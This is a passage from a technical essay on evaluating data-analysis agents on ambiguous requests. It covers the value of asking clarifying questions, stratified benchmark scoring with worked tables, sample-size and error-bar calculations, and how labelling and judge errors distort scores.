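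The results fit this pattern. On BIRD-Full tasks where the agent asked about every listed ambiguity, the plain agent still got 30% wrong and the PlanPool agent 34%, although the same model had solved all of these tasks during filtering. Luck may not be the only reason, since the simulated user's replies may have been less complete than the prepared answers, or the longer conversations may have distracted the agent.

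The filter probably removed many tasks with wrong gold answers, since an agent with the right information would rarely give the same wrong answer.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent can decide when to ask a question by using the value of information, a concept from decision theory. This is the improvement the agent can expect in its result from knowing the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering the question.

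In a simple case, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs *c* and always settles the matter. If the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, it should ask when

$$1 - c > p$$

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user who asks about Copenhagen means June to August, and that asking a question lowers the score by 0.05. The expected score is 0.80 for answering at once and 0.95 for asking, so the agent should ask.

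The result can change if the user is able to correct the agent afterwards. If the agent states which months it used, a user who meant July to September can ask for a new figure, at a cost of 0.10 for the extra effort. Answering at once is then worth 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98. But if such users overlook the note half the time, it is worth only 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.89:

| Situation | Answer at once | Ask first |
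|---|---|---|
| The user cannot correct the answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The user always notices the months and corrects them | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The user notices half the time | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The same rule applies to uncooperative queries. If no place has more than a 1% chance of being the one the user means, a guess has an expected value of at most 0.01, so almost any question is worth asking.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. The agent may not know whether the user wants the mean or the median, but both are 18.0 for the city station in June to August, so the user's answer would not change the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise this objection to methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. A data agent can often check whether the answer matters by computing the result under several readings before it asks.

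They tested the assistant on general-knowledge questions and simulated household tasks, not on data analysis. In the household tasks, when the assistant had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. In one general-knowledge experiment, only their assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct an answer than when they could not. All the users were simulated, and the assistant used a language model to estimate the probabilities and the value of each answer.

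They also use a score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each question or correction from the correctness of the answer. On BIRD-Lite, PlanPool gained 7.0 points of accuracy but asked 1.9 more questions, so it beats the plain agent on this score only if the penalty per question is less than about 3.7% of the value of a correct answer. On BIRD-Full, accuracy did not change, so the extra questions are not worth asking, however small the penalty, if accuracy is all that matters.

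### Asking the user or choosing for them

Li and colleagues think that more than accuracy matters. Under their definitions, an agent that doesn't ask about a listed ambiguity cannot have a grounded success, even if its choice was sensible. Gomm and colleagues think that a user who leaves reasonable options open has allowed the system to choose among them, so an agent can handle an ambiguous cooperative query well without asking anything.

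The best argument for the stricter rule is that a benchmark records only one user's intention. An agent that silently picks the matching interpretation is marked correct, but it would fail a user who typed the same words and meant something else. Li and colleagues also excluded purely technical ambiguities, such as the number of decimal places, and kept those that can critically affect the result. If only the user can resolve the remaining ambiguities, the 40.4% of ungrounded successes on BIRD-Lite shows how much of the agent's accuracy depends on luck.

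The best argument for letting the agent choose is that questions take effort, and users leave details out partly to avoid that effort. In the museum task, the PlanPool agent asked whether to sort the artifacts in descending order, although almost anyone looking for the most urgent cases would want them at the top. If an agent sorts the list sensibly and shows it to the user, the user can easily correct it. This fits Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort.

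The BIRD-Lite figures give this argument some support. The plain agent was right on 80% of the tasks where it asked about every detail and on 70% of those where it did not ask about at least one. If the unasked details had been impossible to guess, the second figure would be far lower, so many of them probably had a natural default or an answer the agent could find in the database. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups contain different tasks and a reply to one question may have settled another.

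Neither rule suits every query, and a single request can contain details that call for different rules. No amount of good judgement would have led the agent to the museum's formula, which adds three ratings and then multiplies the total by a number that depends on the artifact's condition. The sort order needed no question. A benchmark should therefore apply the rules to each missing detail separately:

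| Missing detail | Example | What to reward |
|---|---|---|
| A convention settles it | Whether "$100+" includes exactly $100 | Answering; a question is needless |
| Several options are reasonable and a mistake is easy to correct | Which months count as summer | A reasonable, disclosed choice, or a question that is worth its cost |
| Several options are reasonable but a mistake is hard to undo | Which customers count as inactive, before the agent deletes their records | Asking first |
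| Only the user knows | The museum's formula | Asking, or declining if nobody can reply; a lucky guess earns nothing |

Li and colleagues' rule fits the last two rows, and Gomm and colleagues' position fits the second. In BIRD-Interact, 190 of the 600 tasks involve managing the database, for example by changing or deleting records, so tasks where a mistake could be hard to undo are not rare.

To follow this scheme, a benchmark has to let agents disclose their choices. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agent's final answer is only an SQL query, so an agent that made a reasonable choice had nowhere to tell the user about it. The results therefore don't show whether the agent would have disclosed the choice or never noticed making it.

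## Building a stratified evaluation

A stratified evaluation labels each query by type and scores each type by a rule that suits it. Gomm and colleagues recommend it as an immediate step, because researchers can label an existing benchmark without changing its queries. The advice also applies to many other benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 61% define what they measure as a combination of elements, and advised builders to measure each element separately.

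Gomm and colleagues propose the labels but don't set out a full procedure. The steps below fill it in with methods from the audits and experiments on data agents:

| Step | What the evaluator does | Is an existing benchmark enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting | States what the user knows and which data the agent receives | Yes |
| 2. Labels | Records who settles each detail, and derives the type | Yes, with new annotations |
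| 3. Gold answers | Checks and corrects them | Yes |
| 4. Scoring | Applies a separate rule to each type | Only for unambiguous queries; the rest need lists of accepted readings or a simulated user |
| 5. Matched versions | Writes versions of a task that differ in one detail | No, this takes new queries and sometimes new data |
| 6. Report | Gives each type's score, number of queries and error bar | Yes |

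### Describing the setting and labelling the queries

A query's type depends on its setting, so the evaluator should describe the setting before anyone labels the queries. For the small temperature file, the description might read: "The user belongs to a swimming club in Copenhagen, knows that the file covers the city, and has not opened it. The agent receives the file and today's date, but no record of earlier requests." The description should also state whose conventions apply, such as which day starts the week.

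Labellers then record who, if anyone, can settle each detail the answer depends on. This takes longer than recording only the final type, but it lets later researchers reclassify the queries under a different scheme. Definitions of the types vary between benchmarks. *Query Carefully* (2025), which tests text-to-SQL systems on a biomedical database, counts questions with several plausible readings as unanswerable, but Gomm and colleagues would call many of these cooperative.

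At least two people who know the users' field should label each query independently. A language model can draft labels too, but people should commit to their own before they see the draft, so that it doesn't sway them.

### Checking the answers and choosing the rules

The gold answers for unambiguous queries matter most, because the score on those queries depends entirely on them. An AI reviewer can help find errors but can't replace experts. When Jin and colleagues checked their reviewer's reports on BIRD Mini-Dev, 83% of its flags were correct, and it caught 86% of the errors that Arcwise's experts had already reported. Experts therefore need to confirm each flag and read a random sample of the queries the reviewer passed.

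An ambiguous question needs a correct reference SQL query for every accepted interpretation. Sullutrone and colleagues use language-model judges to check, in separate stages, whether a question truly belongs to its category or fits it only superficially, and whether the reference query for each interpretation is valid.

Each type of query then has its own scoring rule: an exact match for unambiguous queries, a defensible and disclosed choice of interpretation for ambiguous ones, and a useful question or refusal for uncooperative ones. For ambiguous queries, the evaluator should record the choice separately from the computation, or the results will again combine the two. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) sorts questions into two types to compare performance at different levels of ambiguity, but its ten-point scale for open-ended questions gives only one point for the quality of the interpretation,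 so a well-written query based on an odd reading could still score highly. *ARCS* provides annotations for scoring disambiguation separately from SQL generation, which is closer to what a stratified evaluation needs.

### Writing matched versions

Even correct labels leave the problem that ambiguous queries may be harder to compute. Matched versions deal with it by changing how much one request specifies. In this example from the temperature file, only the months vary:

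| Version | Request | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | "What was the mean temperature at the city station from July to September, over 2024 and 2025?" | 17.0 |
| Ambiguous | "What was the mean temperature at the city station in summer, over 2024 and 2025?" | 17.0 or 18.0, with the months stated |
| Uncooperative | "What was the mean temperature at the city station during our club's season, over 2024 and 2025?" | Asking when the season is, then 17.0 |

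Stoisser and colleagues used four conditions to decide which edited tasks to keep. An ambiguous version must have at least two reasonable readings, and these must remain plausible after someone inspects the data. The choice between them must matter, and the edit must not remove anything else. The summer request passes, because June to August gives 18.0 and July to September gives 17.0. If the file had a column called "summer mean", the request would fail the second condition.

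Many tasks fail this check. Stoisser and colleagues screened 149 and kept 112, rejecting some because the data still revealed the missing detail. Running five models on the remaining tasks under all three conditions (full, ambiguous, and ambiguous with a chance to ask) took about 2,970 hours of computing time. Text-to-SQL queries usually take far less computing time than these modelling tasks, so expert time would be the main expense there.

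### A results table for two systems

Systems A and B from the earlier example both scored 51% on a benchmark with one gold answer per question, although A executed correctly 90% of the time and B only 70%. Suppose they now take a stratified test of 1,000 queries, in which they can explain their choices and ask questions. An expert panel accepts A's reading of 80% of the ambiguous queries and B's reading of 90%. These figures and the calculations that follow are illustrations, not published results. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

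| Type | What the score counts | Queries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Correct result | 300 | 90% (86–93) | 70% (65–75) |
| Unambiguous | Needless question | 300 | 3% (2–6) | 12% (9–16) |
| Ambiguous | Accepted reading, correctly computed | 500 | 72% (68–76) | 63% (59–67) |
| Ambiguous | Reply states the choices that matter | 500 | 40% (36–44) | 85% (82–88) |
| Uncooperative | Asks for the missing detail | 200 | 30% (24–37) | 80% (74–85) |

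A's developers can see that their system computes well but rarely detects or reports what a request leaves unspecified. B's developers should improve the code B generates, and perhaps reduce how often it requests clarification when a request is already clear.

A buyer may still want one number. The evaluator can provide it by weighting each type's score $s_t$ by its share $\pi_t$ of the queries that the buyer's own staff ask. If the types' standard errors are $\mathrm{SE}_t$, then

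$$S_{\text{buyer}} = \sum_t \pi_t s_t, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{buyer}} = \sqrt{\sum_t \pi_t^2\, \mathrm{SE}_t^2}$$

For a company with 70% unambiguous, 20% ambiguous and 10% uncooperative queries, system A scores

$$0.70 \times 90 + 0.20 \times 72 + 0.10 \times 30 = 80.4$$

The table repeats this for other mixes, using the correct results on unambiguous queries, the correctly computed readings on ambiguous ones and the questions asked on uncooperative ones. Each cell gives the score and its standard error in percentage points:

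| Unambiguous / ambiguous / uncooperative | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 80.4 ± 1.3 | 69.6 ± 1.9 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 (the test's own mix) | 69.0 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 1.5 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 58.8 ± 1.6 | 71.2 ± 1.5 |

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing such deployment-weighted scores alongside a benchmark's usual average. An average that gives every type the same weight is no substitute. With equal weights, B would beat A by 71% to 64%, which would mislead the company in the first row. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), on models that process images and text, reports both an equal-weight average and one that keeps the observed mix, and notes that they measure different things.

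The buyer has to estimate the mix, usually by labelling a sample of logged queries. If 40 of 200 logged queries are uncooperative, the estimated share is 20%, with a standard error of nearly 3 points. Moving 3 points of the mix from unambiguous to uncooperative lowers A's score by 1.8 points and raises B's by 0.3. The logged mix can also differ from what people would ask of a better tool, because they stop asking questions that their current tool handles badly.

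Reweighting also assumes that the test queries of each type are about as hard as the buyer's. It counts a wrong figure in a report and a failure to ask as equally bad, so a buyer who considers one worse should give it more weight.

### How many queries each type needs

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer queries behind each score. If an agent answers a share *p* of *n* independent queries correctly, the standard error is

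$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

KramaBench has 104 tasks. If 20% of them were unambiguous, about 21 would remain, and a score of 70% on those would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 21} = 0.10$, or 10 points. To bring the error down to 3 points, the evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.03^2} \approx 233$$

unambiguous queries, which means labelling about 1,170 queries if only a fifth are unambiguous. A 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points is stricter still and takes about 900 unambiguous queries, or nearly 4,500 in all.

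Existing test sets vary widely in size. *Query Carefully* has 10 questions in each of its categories. The split of AMBROSIA described in *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) has 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous test questions. At a score of 70%, the standard error would be about 14 points with 10 questions, 4 points with 131 and 3 points with 309.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, is too narrow for small groups, and it has zero width if an agent gets everything right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and a separate analysis for each sub-task. On 21 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 85% for a score of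 70%, and from 85% to 100% for a perfect score.

Comparing two systems takes less data when both answer the same queries. Suppose both score 70% on 233 queries and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the queries. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if each had answered a different set. Using matched versions of a task improves precision in a similar way, but small samples still leave wide intervals. With 51 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues estimate that hiding the target lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18.

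Queries about the same database are not independent, since an agent that misreads a column may fail on all of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. With *m* queries per source and a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same source, the textbook formula multiplies the standard error by

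$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

On software tasks from a small number of code repositories, Qiu estimated $\rho$ at about 0.037. If databases behave like those repositories, 240 unambiguous queries spread evenly over 12 databases would give a standard error of 3.9 points instead of 3.0. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 800 queries from the same 12 databases, but only about 400 if they came from 20 databases.

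All these error bars describe how far a score might differ on other queries of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on that wider population generalized accuracy, and performance on the test's own questions benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy has a smaller error because it doesn't involve generalising to new questions. A report should state which one it means. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

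### What labelling errors do to the scores

A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the queries labelled unambiguous are really ambiguous. An agent with execution skill *e* that picks the gold reading of an ambiguous query with probability *a* will then appear to execute at

$$\hat{e} = e\,[(1 - \varepsilon) + \varepsilon a]$$

For system A, with *e* = 0.90, *a* = 0.50 and 10% of the labels wrong, this gives

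$$0.90 \times (0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.50) = 0.855$$

System B, which picks the gold reading 83% of the time, falls only from 0.70 to 0.688. The errors therefore shrink the gap between the systems from 20 points to less than 17, and some of A's disagreements with the annotator are scored as faulty computation.

Experts can estimate $\varepsilon$ by relabelling a random sample of the "unambiguous" queries. The evaluator then subtracts the contribution of the mislabelled ones, using A's score of 0.45 on ambiguous queries with a single gold answer:

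$$e = \frac{0.855 - 0.10 \times 0.45}{0.90} = 0.90$$

This correction assumes that the mislabelled queries are like other ambiguous ones, which is probably false because a labeller mistook them for clear ones. If A picked the gold reading of 80% of them, its apparent score would be 0.882 and the correction would raise it to 0.93, which is too high. Removing the mislabelled queries is safer than correcting for them whenever experts can check them all.

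Labelling errors distort results most for rare query types. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) simulated a perfect medical test for a disease that affects 10% of patients. When the labels wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, the test appeared to detect only 53% of cases. Similarly, if 100 of 1,000 queries are uncooperative and the labeller wrongly gives 90 others that label, an agent that asks exactly when it should will ask on only 100 of the 190 labelled queries, or 53%. Experts can remove these errors by reviewing only those 190 queries, but they would still miss any uncooperative queries that the labeller had classified as another type.

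Language models that judge the responses make mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a set of responses that people have also judged. If the judge approves a share $\hat{p}$ of all responses, accepts a share $q_1$ of the good ones and rejects a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

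Suppose the scores of 72% and 63% on ambiguous queries came from a judge that accepts 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones. The corrected scores are 70% for A and 55% for B, so the judge's errors had reduced A's lead from 15 points to 9. The correction relies on a human-checked set of responses to estimate the judge's error rates. If that set has 100 good and 100 bad responses, A's corrected score has a standard error of about 4 points, even with unlimited test queries. If the judge's error rates depend on a system's style, each system needs its own human-checked set.

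### Threats to the labels

Informed people will disagree about some queries, and forcing a majority label hides the disagreement. Bean and colleagues advise builders to use metrics that capture how much subjective labels vary instead of reducing them to a single value. A benchmark could group contested queries separately and report execution accuracy with and without them. But the queries that everyone calls unambiguous are probably simple lookups, so the score on those alone may overstate how well an agent handles complex analysis.

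A language-model labeller may share the assumptions of the agent under test. A model that always takes summer to mean June to August could label the Copenhagen question unambiguous and supply 18.0 as the gold answer. An agent built on the same model would then get credit for correct execution, and an agent that used July to September would appear to have miscalculated.

Using labellers from several model families reduces this risk. Stoisser and colleagues checked their tasks with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found broadly similar agreement with the human decisions. When they used GPT instead of Claude to judge the agents' metric choices, the measured rates of misreading changed by at most 4 points. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may all interpret "summer" the same way. Only human labels can reveal such a shared interpretation,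 so a human-labelled sample is still necessary.

A query's type can also change when the agent gains context. Once an agent remembers that the swimming club's season runs from July to September, the request about "our club's season" is no longer uncooperative, and the agent doesn't need to ask for the dates. An evaluator who keeps the old label would penalise the agent for using its memory well. Evaluators should therefore label each query together with a fixed set of context, and relabel it whenever that context changes. Running the same request with and without the club's history also makes a good matched test, but it covers only the history that the evaluator wrote, while a real agent's memory differs from user to user and keeps growing.

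Finally, developers may train an agent to recognise a type from its wording. In Ambig-DS, the ambiguous target tasks ask for a "value" and offer columns called `val_1` and `val_2`, so an agent could learn to ask a question whenever it sees those names. This can happen without anyone copying test questions because, as Bean and colleagues point out, repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark select techniques that happen to suit it.

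Evaluators can make it harder for agents to guess a query's type from its wording by using identical wording for different types, so that the type depends on the data. A request for Fresno schools, for example, can change type depending on whether the data has a county column. Evaluators can also train a simple classifier on the wording alone. If it predicts the types much better than chance, an agent could do the same without looking at the data. A private set of queries, written by different people, would show whether an agent's skill carries over to new queries. However, some clues in natural wording are legitimate, since a request for the "best" of something often doesn't specify the measure. Removing such clues would make a benchmark harder to game but less like real use.

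Even with sound labels, the separate scores might not measure separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard criteria: tests of the same ability should agree, and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable. An evaluator could split the unambiguous queries in half and score many agents on each half. The two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the share of ambiguous queries on which the agents choose an accepted reading. If all the correlations are equally high, reporting the scores separately adds little. This check needs far more agents than most studies include. With 16 agents, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.84.
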